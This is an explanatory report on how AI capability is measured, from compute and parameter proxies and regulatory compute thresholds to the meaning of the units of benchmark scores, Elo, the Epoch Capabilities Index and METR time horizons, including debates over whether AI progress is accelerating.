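| 0.9 | 86% | 140.5 | 128–153 | 25% |

A proxy that has a correlation of 0.24 with a trait is only slightly better than chance at telling which of two people ranks higher on that trait. Even with a correlation of 0.9, it ranks one pair in seven incorrectly, and of the people who are 3 standard deviations above the mean on the proxy, only a quarter are at least that far above the mean on the trait.

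A high correlation also doesn't establish the shape of the relationship. The numbers from 1 to 10 correlate at 0.97 with their squares and at 0.95 with their logarithms. So a modeller who knows only that a proxy correlates at about 0.95 with capability can't tell whether doubling the proxy doubles capability, quadruples it or adds a fixed amount.

### Brain volume and reaction time in people

In 1991 an early study using magnetic resonance imaging found a correlation of 0.51 between brain volume and IQ in 20 men. Later studies mostly found much weaker correlations. Four meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, give these estimates:

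| Year | Independent samples | People | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 33 | 1,530 | 0.33 |
| 2015 | 120 | 6,778 | 0.24 |
| 2017 | 32 | 1,758 | 0.31 |
| 2022 | 194 | 26,764 | 0.24 |

The 2005 and 2017 analyses adjusted the correlations upwards where a study had tested people of unusually similar ability. The 2015 analysis did not, and it found signs that researchers had published strong results more readily than weak ones. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) covers 432 reasonable ways to choose and combine the data. Most gave a correlation in the mid-0.20s, and the extremes were 0.10 and 0.37. Those extremes correspond to correctly picking the more intelligent of two people 53% and 62% of the time, so the dispute over method makes little practical difference.

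Large single samples give similar results. Gideon Nave and colleagues found a correlation of 0.19 between brain size and scores on one short reasoning test in 13,608 participants in the UK Biobank, a long-running health study. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* combined four cognitive tests into a general factor, a single statistical dimension behind the scores. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports that this factor had a correlation of 0.276 with brain size in 18,426 people. Better tests give somewhat higher correlations, but even for the best tests the highest estimates are only about 0.4.

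The link between brain size and intelligence does not hold in every comparison. Men have larger brains than women on average, but the average difference in intelligence is very small or zero.

Reaction time is about as informative as brain volume. In 2008 Leah Sheppard and Philip Vernon reviewed 172 studies with about 53,500 participants and found an average correlation of 0.24 between intelligence and speed on simple mental tasks. In 2001 Ian Deary and colleagues reported that, among 900 Scots in their mid-fifties, the correlation was 0.31 for pressing a button as soon as a signal appeared and 0.49 for choosing the right one of four buttons. Speed may be a better proxy when the task requires more thought, but such a task is also more like an ordinary intelligence test. Reaction time fails as a proxy outside humans, since a motion sensor with no intelligence can respond in a millisecond.

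### Brain size and neuron counts across species

An African elephant's brain weighs 4.5 to 5 kg, three or four times as much as a human brain. Since large bodies need large brains to run them, many researchers have used the encephalisation quotient (EQ) instead of absolute brain mass. EQ is a species' brain mass divided by the typical brain mass for an animal of its size. *The elephant brain in numbers* gives an EQ of 7 to 8 for people, about 3 for whales and dolphins, and 1.3 for African elephants, similar to that of a camel or a squirrel.

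The same paper explains that researchers came to regard EQ as the best proxy because it puts humans far ahead of every other species. The human lead is therefore weak evidence that EQ measures intelligence. The ratio also depends on the comparison group. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* puts the human value at seven relative to other mammals but three relative to other primates. It adds that EQ fails to explain why gorillas seem to have greater cognitive ability than capuchin monkeys, which have a higher EQ.

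In 2007 Robert Deaner and colleagues found that absolute brain size predicted cognitive performance across non-human primates better than EQ did. *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* calls this result counterintuitive. If larger bodies take up more of a brain's processing capacity, the smaller of two species with equally large brains should have the advantage. The effects of brain size and body size are hard to separate because, according to *Whatever you want*, body size accounts for more than 90% of the variation in brain size among primates.

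In the largest direct comparison, Evan MacLean and colleagues tested 567 animals of 36 species in 2014. In one task, an animal learned to take food from the open end of an opaque cylinder. The experimenters then replaced it with a transparent one, and the animal had to go round to the opening instead of reaching straight for the visible food. In the other task, the animal had to stop searching in a familiar place after seeing the food move. Absolute brain volume was the best predictor of success. *The comparative science of "self-control"* praises the breadth of the data but argues that they provide little evidence about how self-control evolved.

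Some animals with very small brains do well on the cylinder task. Isaksson, Urhan and Brodin (2018), in *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird*, report that great tits succeeded 80% of the time, almost as often as crows and apes, though their brains have only 0.1% of the volume of a chimpanzee's. *Fish perform like mammals and birds in inhibitory motor control tasks* found that guppies also do well, with brains less than a hundredth the size of the smallest in MacLean's comparison. The task may be too easy to reveal differences in intelligence, or brain volume may be a poor proxy for intelligence when brains are built differently. Chappell (2016), in *Bird brains*, notes that brain size predicts success on this type of task among birds, but that birds do as well as primates with much larger brains.

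Neuron counts help explain the birds' results. The part of a crow's brain that corresponds to the cortex has about as many neurons as the cortex of some monkeys, in a much smaller volume. *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* argues that the number of neurons in the cortex is a major determinant of a species' cognitive ability, but acknowledges that systematic tests across species have only recently become available.

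Whether elephants have more neurons than humans depends on which part of the brain researchers count. *The elephant brain in numbers* reports 257 billion neurons in an elephant's brain, three times as many as in a human's. Nearly 98% of them are in the cerebellum, which mainly helps to control movement. The elephant's cortex has only 5.6 billion, about a third of the human number. There are good independent reasons to focus on the cortex, but even that count may not rank humans first. A 2014 study estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has 37 billion neurons in its cortex, about twice as many as a human.

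*Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes* calls neuron number the most feasible and easily measured proxy for cognitive ability, but notes that this measure leaves out much, including the connections between neurons, the distances between them and the speed of their signals. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* considers the correlation between neuron count and cognitive performance too noisy for researchers to infer an extinct animal's behaviour from an estimated count.

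Researchers can check human brain volume against IQ tests designed for people, but they have no accepted test that is equally suitable for an elephant, a crow and a guppy. If brain size and puzzle scores give different rankings of species by intelligence, either ranking could be wrong.

### Parameters, compute and prediction error

For language models, the usual physical proxies are size and computing power. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. Its training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or arithmetic steps, in the training run. A common estimate is 6 × parameters × tokens of training text, so a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens took about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model's prediction error, or loss, as a function of compute, size and the amount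 of data.

Parameter count is the weakest of these proxies because it doesn't account for training. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed the company's earlier model Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. The two training runs used similar amounts of compute.

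Training compute reflects both a model's size and the amount of data it was trained on. How well it predicts test scores depends on which models are compared. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analyzed the scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. Differences in training compute explained 32% of the variation in scores across all the models and 45% among those from major developers. Within a single company, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times as much compute as one at the 90th percentile to reach the same score.

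For models that were among the best of their time, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance to compute. This is compatible with the 32%, which describes variation among hundreds of models, because the higher figure breaks down the score of a single top model. The compute behind the top-scoring model grew by a factor of almost 5,000 over the period, which outweighed everything else.

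Compute predicts the best score developers can reach better than it predicts the score of a particular model. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used about 7,000 evaluated models to estimate the score that only the top 2% exceed at each level of compute. For models built on 10^24 FLOP of pretraining, this threshold was 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on hard mathematics problems. On four of six benchmarks, the relationship fitted to one period still fit well in the next. In mathematics, the top 2% threshold kept rising because developers found ways to get better results from the same compute.

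Ivanov's study of perplexity relied on the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the index and uses it to place 179 models on one scale using 38 benchmarks. Each tenfold increase in training compute adds roughly the same number of points to a model's capability score, but the size of that increase is uncertain. GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Closing that gap with compute alone would take about 500 times as much compute on the average slope, but between 190 and 6,300 times as much on the slopes of the three model families examined.

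*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) found that benchmark accuracy can be predicted from training compute. But forecasts based on smaller models get worse as the gap in compute between them and the larger model grows. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) found such forecasts useful only when the smaller models had at least about a hundredth of the larger model's compute.

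Prediction error follows compute more regularly than exam scores do, but the choice of scale matters here too. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) uses an idealised model in which a task consists of T tokens and the chance of getting them all right is e^(−LT), where L is the part of the loss that better training could remove. Under a well-known scaling law, halving L takes about 90 times as much compute. The table starts from an L of 0.01.

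| Training compute | L | Success on a 100-token task | Task length with 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 37% | 69 tokens |
| 90 | 0.005 | 61% | 139 tokens |
| 8,100 | 0.0025 | 78% | 277 tokens |
| 729,000 | 0.00125 | 88% | 555 tokens |

From each of the table's four models to the next, the loss halves, the success rate rises by less than before and the task length doubles. Fogelson and colleagues show that the choice between such measures can reverse a forecast. Because hardware and algorithms improve for everyone, developers with small budgets eventually catch up with those who spend exponentially more on a score with a maximum, but the richer developers can stay ahead forever on a measure without one, such as task length.

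### How the relation shifts

AI models get more out of each operation every year, whereas an adult human brain does not become more intelligent per cubic centimetre. Ho and colleagues estimate that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about 6 each year, with a range from 1 (no change) to 50. Mertens and colleagues found that improvements shared across the field cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or a little over threefold a year. The smallest training run with which a major developer reached a modest score on MMLU-Pro shrank 50-fold.

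Distillation, training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, further weakens the relation between training compute and ability. The small model gains abilities that came from the larger model's training, so its own training compute understates what it can do. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate of algorithmic progress for this reason. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) makes the same point about distillation, and adds that a little extra training can teach a model to benefit from more compute at run time.

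A model can reason at length or make many attempts at a problem at run time without changing its training compute. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might require only 10^24 in a model that uses more compute at run time. However, according to *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), many run-time techniques plateau, and a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times the usual run-time compute might be unable to use most of it.

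### Compute thresholds in law

Legislators use training compute despite these problems. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which gives its developer extra duties (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*, July 2026 text). The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* page describes training compute as one of several relevant approximations of capability, and defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Applying this definition therefore requires only a way to rank models, without a unit of capability.

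The Act also allows for the threshold misclassifying models in either direction. The developer of a model above the threshold can present evidence that it does not pose a systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria that include its parameters, data and compute, listed in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*. The Commission can change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve.

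A regulator can compensate for a rough proxy by examining more models than it aims to find. Suppose the logarithm of compute correlates at 0.9 with capability, both are normally distributed, and a regulator wants to find the most capable tenth of models. Examining the tenth with the most compute would find about 69% of them. Examining the top fifth by compute would find about 91%, although more than half of the models examined would not be among the most capable tenth. Closer tests could then rule those out. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends using compute this way, as an initial metric to identify models for further evaluation, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) likewise describes it as an initial filter.

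Critics doubt that fixed compute thresholds will keep working as a filter. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Sara Hooker, who calls them "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today will take about 2.8 × 10^23 in two years, and a threshold still set at 10^25 would miss new models that have it. This matters more if the danger lies in a fixed ability, such as helping someone make a weapon, than if the law aims only at the most advanced models of the day, which will probably use far more compute by then.

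Thresholds also give developers a reason to weaken the correlation between training compute and capability. A company can avoid the extra duties by using distillation or run-time reasoning to stay below the threshold without giving up much capability. Ansari found that the EU threshold, the 10^26 FLOP reporting threshold in a since-revoked US executive order and the UK's emerging code of practice all leave out compute used at run time. This is a serious gap, but legislators can close it by adding run-time compute or direct tests of capability.

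### Why a growth model needs more

A regulator who misjudges an AI model can test it and correct the mistake, but a growth model's forecast can't be corrected this way. The forecast depends on how much capability each additional computing operation adds, including at levels of compute that nobody has reached.

If training compute grows fivefold a year, a modeller who uses compute as the measure of capability will find exponential growth. Ho and colleagues' capability score rises with the logarithm of compute, so the same increase in compute adds about 0.27 points each year, which is linear growth. Both measures rank models trained with the same methods in the same order, so a regulator could use either.

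Better algorithms would add about another 0.3 points a year on Ho and colleagues' central estimate, so an estimate based only on raw compute would miss about half of the progress in the score. Researchers sometimes correct for this by using effective compute, which multiplies the number of operations by a factor for algorithmic efficiency. This is sensible, but to calculate the factor they have to decide when two models are equally capable, usually from benchmark scores. Doubling effective compute then means matching what the old methods would have achieved with twice as many operations, which does not show how much more intelligent the new model is.

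## What the units of AI capability scales mean

Researchers can also measure AI progress by what systems do, instead of how much computing went into them. Most charts of progress use one of four scales: the percentage of a benchmark's tasks that a model solves, an Elo rating, the Epoch Capabilities Index, or METR's time horizon. Each scale's unit has a definite meaning, such as one task in a hundred or one minute of human work. It is much less clear whether equal numbers of these units represent equal gains in capability.

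### Percentage scores

On a test of 300 problems, one percentage point is three problems. How much those three problems matter depends on which ones the designer chose. Suppose there are five successive models, where the first can solve every problem up to difficulty level 1, the second up to level 2, and so on up to level 5. Two designers each write a test of 100 problems.

| | Problems at levels 1 to 5 | Scores of the five models |
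|---|---|---|
| Test A | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 20%, 40%, 60%, 80%, 100% |
| Test B | 5, 5, 70, 10, 10 | 5%, 10%, 80%, 90%, 100% |

Someone who saw only Test B would report a breakthrough followed by a slowdown. Progress looks steady on Test A, but there is no more reason to trust Test A than Test B unless the five levels are equally far apart.

The researcher Lizka Vaintrob uses FrontierMath, a set of about 300 hard mathematics problems, to illustrate the problem. A model whose score rises by 20 percentage points has solved about 60 more problems. It may have become much better at mathematics, or it may have acquired one skill that 60 similar problems all require. Even the ranking of two models can be uncertain. If one solves 40% of the ordinary problems and 20% of the hardest, and another solves 60% and 5%, their ranking depends on how much weight someone decides to give the hardest problems.

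Scores also carry little information near the ends of the scale. A model that guesses on a four-option exam gets about 25%, and errors in the answer key can keep a perfect model below 100%. When progress on a benchmark stalls at 95%, the models may still be improving in ways the benchmark can no longer measure.

### Elo ratings

Arpad Elo devised his rating system for chess players. The modern version follows from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every player a strength, γ, and says that the chance of player i beating player j is

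P = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ)

Fogelson and colleagues compare a player's strength to a number of lottery tickets. If one player holds three tickets and the other holds one, the first wins three games out of four. Strength is a ratio scale of winning odds, because the odds of winning equal the ratio of the strengths, γᵢ/γⱼ, and a player with no tickets never wins. A player who doubles in strength therefore doubles the odds of beating every opponent.

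An Elo rating, R, is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of strength, plus a constant that sets the zero point. Subtracting one player's rating from another's removes the constant and gives

odds = 10^((Rᵢ − Rⱼ)/400)

| Rating gap | Odds for the stronger player | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

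Suppose the best chess program gains 40 Elo points every year. Its odds of beating a fixed opponent are then multiplied by 10^(40/400), or about 1.26, every year, so they are ten times as high after a decade and a hundred times as high after two. The same game results therefore show linear progress in Elo and exponential progress in winning odds.

Under the model, if A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, A must beat C at 6 to 1. The model can also fail when players' styles interact as in rock-paper-scissors, because no set of strengths will fit the results.

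Elo works well for games like chess because being good at chess is almost the same as winning. Gregory Lewis, who examined AI capability scales in August 2026 as a contractor for the research group Forethought, sees some problems with it even there. The best chess programs would never lose to a person, however many games they played, so measured by the odds of winning they would be infinitely better. But much of that dominance comes from never making a clear mistake, which is only one part of playing well.

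The unit means less outside games. Some websites rate chatbots by asking users which of two answers they prefer. A gap of 400 points means that users choose one model ten times as often as the other, but a small, consistent advantage could produce those odds. We can also treat an exam as the opponent. A model that answers half the questions correctly has odds of 1 to 1, and a model that answers a third has odds of 1 to 2, so the first is twice as strong at answering those questions. Lewis objects that this doesn't make it twice as good at the subject.

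### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Old benchmarks are too easy for new models and new benchmarks are too hard for old ones, so models from different years have often taken few of the same tests. Ho and colleagues deal with this by estimating the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together. Their equation for the score of a model on a benchmark is

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

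C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. When they are equal, the expected score is 50%. The slope, α, determines how sharply the benchmark separates models. When α is high, scores rise from nearly 0% to nearly 100% over a narrow range of capability. A program searches for the values of C, D and α whose predicted scores come closest to 1,324 actual scores.

As in the Rasch model, the scores don't determine the scale's zero or unit. Ho and colleagues set both by assigning WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. One unit of capability is the improvement that multiplies a model's odds on WinoGrande (its score divided by its shortfall from 100%) by 2.72. Models with capabilities of 0, 1 and 2 should score 50%, 73% and 88% on it. Epoch's public index uses a different zero and unit, which put GPT-5 at 150 instead of 2.65.

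The spacing between models comes from the assumed curve, σ. Ho and colleagues wanted the simplest relationship they could find, in which scores rise roughly in proportion to capability until the benchmark becomes too easy. They also note that real scores tend to follow S-shaped curves as compute increases. But there are many S-shaped curves. For example, in Fogelson and colleagues' idealised task, a model must get every token right, and its score is e^(−e^(−x)), where x rises with the logarithm of compute. The table shows what three curves imply about four models that score 27%, 50%, 73% and 88% on one benchmark.

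| Assumed curve | Gain from 27% to 50% | From 50% to 73% | From 73% to 88% |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ(x), as in the Epoch index | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| e^(−e^(−x)) | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| 1 − e^(−e^x) | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.48 |

All three curves fit the four scores perfectly, but progress is steady on the first, speeds up on the second and slows down on the third. Results from many overlapping benchmarks can narrow the choice of curve if every benchmark has a curve of the same shape, which Lewis doubts. If the shapes can differ, the data give only a ranking, as does the Rasch model without its assumed curve.

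Lewis considers the exact choice of curve a fairly minor problem, since the index has a correlation of about 0.97 with models' rank. But that correlation isn't evidence that the index has equal intervals. A developer that releases one large upgrade raises the top rank by one, but splitting the same upgrade into a hundred small releases would raise it by a hundred. Rank would therefore be a bad measure of the speed of progress, even though a chart of it looks much like a chart of the index.

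### METR's time horizon

METR's scale uses human working time. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an AI agent should succeed half the time. METR pays people to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and usually takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the length of the task. AI agents then attempt each task six times. For each agent, METR fits a curve that gives the chance of success on a task of length t:

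P = σ(β(log h − log t))

The time horizon is h, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With natural logarithms, the equation is the same as P = h^β/(h^β + t^β). If β is 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model, with the agent's strength and the task's strength both measured in minutes. An agent with β = 1 and a horizon of two hours would succeed at 80% of half-hour tasks, so its 80% time horizon would be half an hour. It would succeed at 67% of one-hour tasks and 33% of four-hour tasks.

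A two-hour horizon means that an agent is predicted to succeed at about half of the tasks that take people two hours. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The success rate is an average, and the odds can vary widely from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. A long task must also be a coherent whole, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a thousand one-hour tasks rather than one thousand-hour task.

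METR's human testers have about five years of relevant experience on average but are new to the project, so their times are closer to a new hire's than to those of a colleague who knows the code. METR also warns that its tasks are tidier than most paid work, and that horizons across all economically valuable tasks probably vary by several orders of magnitude. It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable for the task set it used until this autumn.

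On 20 November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of these tasks is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Models did worse on work that required judgement. METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

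Uncertainty about human completion times affects horizons more than trends. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error as large as the usual differences between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts would raise them by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If the testers had been twice as fast, every horizon would be half as long, but the doubling time would be the same.

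However, each doubling of a model's time horizon may not always represent the same gain in capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, and found that difficulty is nearly flat for tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

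### The same progress with two shapes

A chart of time horizons curves steeply upwards, while a chart of the Epoch index rises in an almost straight line. Lewis argues that the two charts show essentially the same trend on different scales. Ho and colleagues had already found a formula connecting the two measures: the time horizon in minutes is e^(3.69C − 4.58), where C is a model's capability score. The formula accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon among models not used to fit it. Each unit of C multiplies the horizon by about 40, so steady growth in the index corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon. Lewis finds the same pattern in METR's own data, where the horizon roughly doubles with each additional 6 percentage points of tasks solved.

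Lewis's main example is Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025 with a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6, released within the next three months with a horizon of 719 minutes.

| Scale | Everything up to Opus 4.5 | From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 293 | 426 |
| Doublings, starting from one minute | 8.2 | 1.3 |

If capability were proportional to minutes, one version update would have been a larger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Lewis finds this absurd. Some of the jump may be error, since Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a 95% confidence interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours for Opus 4.5. On the 80% horizon, the jump was only about 40% as large as all earlier gains combined. But better data would not remove the problem, because whenever an exponentially growing quantity more than doubles, the latest gain exceeds the sum of the earlier ones.

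Lewis suggests that time horizons grow exponentially because the time people need for a task rises so steeply as the task gets harder for them. A mathematics student might need an hour for an exam question that would take a beginner weeks with the textbooks, yet few people would call the student hundreds of times as able. If each equal step in difficulty multiplies human working time by the same factor, a model that improves in equal steps will have an exponentially growing horizon.

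Lewis accepts that the opposite reading is possible, in which time is the right unit for capability and test scores compress it. The data cannot show which reading is right, because both predict the same successes and failures on every task.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Epoch AI compared trends on four measures and found strong evidence of acceleration on three: its own index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index built from mathematics benchmarks. It attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which arrived in 2024. Lewis points out that the tests changed at about the same time.

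Roughly the shortest quarter of METR's tasks are single steps of software work, and most of the rest are longer projects. If a model's success rate on single steps rises from 90% to 95%, its success rate on tasks that need 20 such steps in a row rises from 12% to 36%. Longer tasks therefore separate models more sharply, and steady progress would seem to speed up when models reached them. METR fits a single curve to both types of task. One sign that the curve fits poorly is that counting the short tasks Opus 4.6 failed as successes lowers its estimated horizon by about a quarter.

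The benchmarks in the Epoch index also changed. Those from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as earlier ones, and most test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Reasoning models do best on these tasks, so adding such tests may have made the whole index favour them. WeirdML, the only measure that shows no acceleration, is a single benchmark that separates models less sharply.

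Lewis calls this explanation far from conclusive. The same evidence would appear if reasoning models had brought a real acceleration, mainly in reasoning. Even so, three measures with the same bend are weaker evidence than three independent confirmations. Vaintrob suggests more generally that twenty benchmarks with the same trend might amount to only about three data points.

### In defence of the units

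Epoch treats its index as linear in capability, or at least in how impressive models are, though it grants that other things people care about may not rise in proportion to the index. Ho and colleagues offer some support for this. Their method used no release dates or compute figures, yet the capability of the best models rose in a nearly straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). The ranking also matched users' experience. Straight trends are convenient for forecasting, but the same trends are just as regular when expressed as exponentials in minutes, so their regularity doesn't show which scale has equal intervals.

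In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed the time horizon because the real-world meaning of benchmark scores was unclear. The time horizon expresses AI performance in terms of how long tasks take humans, and people already measure work in time.

Vaintrob draws a distinction that supports METR here, between measures with natural units, which estimate some quantity in the world, and arbitrary mixtures of tasks, whose score is the share completed. Her natural measures include time horizons, the profits of AI agents and how much faster people work with AI. She places Elo ratings in a group in between, with exact units that come from the activity itself. She would use mixtures of tasks only to rank models roughly or to record milestones, and would not draw trend lines through their scores.

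This is a good argument for taking the minutes literally. A manager who wants to know how long a job an AI agent can take on doesn't need to convert the answer into capability, and for that manager the increase from 293 to 719 minutes is larger than all earlier increases combined. Lewis's objection applies to the further claim that AI capability itself is growing exponentially. The manager would still need a horizon measured on the company's own kind of work, which could be very different from METR's figure.

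### Exponential or S-shaped growth

METR found that an exponential curve fitted the horizons of models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It rejected an S-curve because growth had not begun to slow. Ge, Bastani and Bastani disputed this in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026). They fitted an S-curve to 15 leading models released up to November 2025, and its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, fell on 6 June 2025. The S-curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

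Those errors are in minutes, but METR fitted its curve to the logarithms of the horizons. Missing a three-hour horizon by 10% is an error of 18 minutes. Missing a three-minute horizon by half is an error of only a minute and a half, but it is the larger error in logarithms. An S-curve that follows the last few models closely will therefore fit better in minutes, but not necessarily in logarithms. Ge and colleagues say the comparison is not fair. They wanted to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, and they regarded continued exponential growth as plausible.

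Results from later AI models have ruled out Ge and colleagues' S-curve. Such a curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after that point with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the ceiling could not have been much above five hours. Opus 4.6 reached twelve hours in the month the paper appeared. Ge and colleagues' second model, which multiplied the contributions of basic training and reasoning, stayed close to METR's projection until July 2026 and then began to level off. METR's November figures are evidence against this model too.

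A plateau could still come later. METR points out that the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data can greatly move the estimated ceiling. If models stop improving, they will stop on every scale that ranks them in the same order. The date of an inflection point, however, depends on the scale, because the logarithm of an S-curve bends downwards from the start and has no inflection point.

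### Is Anthropic improving its models twice as fast?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. AP (2026) reported that the company was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

The estimate rests on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. A ratio of two rates requires a scale with equal intervals, though not a true zero. The table shows an imaginary developer whose index rises by 10 points in one year and 19 in the next. Its time horizon doubles with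 every 5 points, and its odds on one benchmark grow 2.72-fold.

| Scale | Start | After one year | After two years | Second gain divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index | 100 | 110 | 129 | 1.9 |
| Time horizon | 1 hour | 4 hours | 56 hours | 17 |
| Benchmark score | 50% | 88% | 99.7% | 0.3 |

The developer's progress has sped up 1.9-fold, 17-fold or not at all, depending on the scale. Few people would trust the benchmark score so close to its ceiling, but the choice between the other two scales is the one Lewis describes. METR's result sounds less dependent on units when stated as about two years of earlier progress in a single year. That comparison still requires extrapolating the old trend, which METR does with a straight line in AECI.

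The estimate is also uncertain on its own scale. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, which would explain that gap. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers and may not carry over to more complex work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the conclusion. The evidence supports faster progress on benchmarks of this type, but "twice as fast" describes the rate of increase in AECI points.

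### Money and productivity

Lewis thinks economic measures are the least bad summary of AI progress, because people already care about them. Dollar amounts also have a true zero, and a company with twice the revenue has twice as much money to spend. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) added up the revenue of leading AI companies, leaving out Google's Gemini. The total grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the first part of 2026.

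The mix of companies explains much of this apparent acceleration. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so Anthropic's share of the total was rising. Suppose one company starts with $10 billion in revenue and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another starts with $1 billion and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed.

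Revenue also depends on prices, and Todd expects competition from open-weight models to keep prices below what AI is worth to its users. A model can improve greatly while its price falls. When only the best product sells, a tiny lead can bring in all the revenue, so revenue doesn't show how large the lead is. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of a government contract that goes to whichever model performs best.

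Productivity seems closer to capability, since it concerns how much more people get done with AI. In early 2025, METR timed experienced software developers on their own projects and found that tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). METR (2026) thought AI was probably helping developers more by early 2026, but could not say how much. It had cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who volunteered and for which tasks, and it could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once.

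Even if researchers could time work perfectly, they would still have to decide what to measure. In a survey of people who use AI at work, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and value. Someone who uses AI to finish ten small jobs in an hour instead of a day is much faster at them, but the gain in value may be close to zero if those jobs were not worth doing before.

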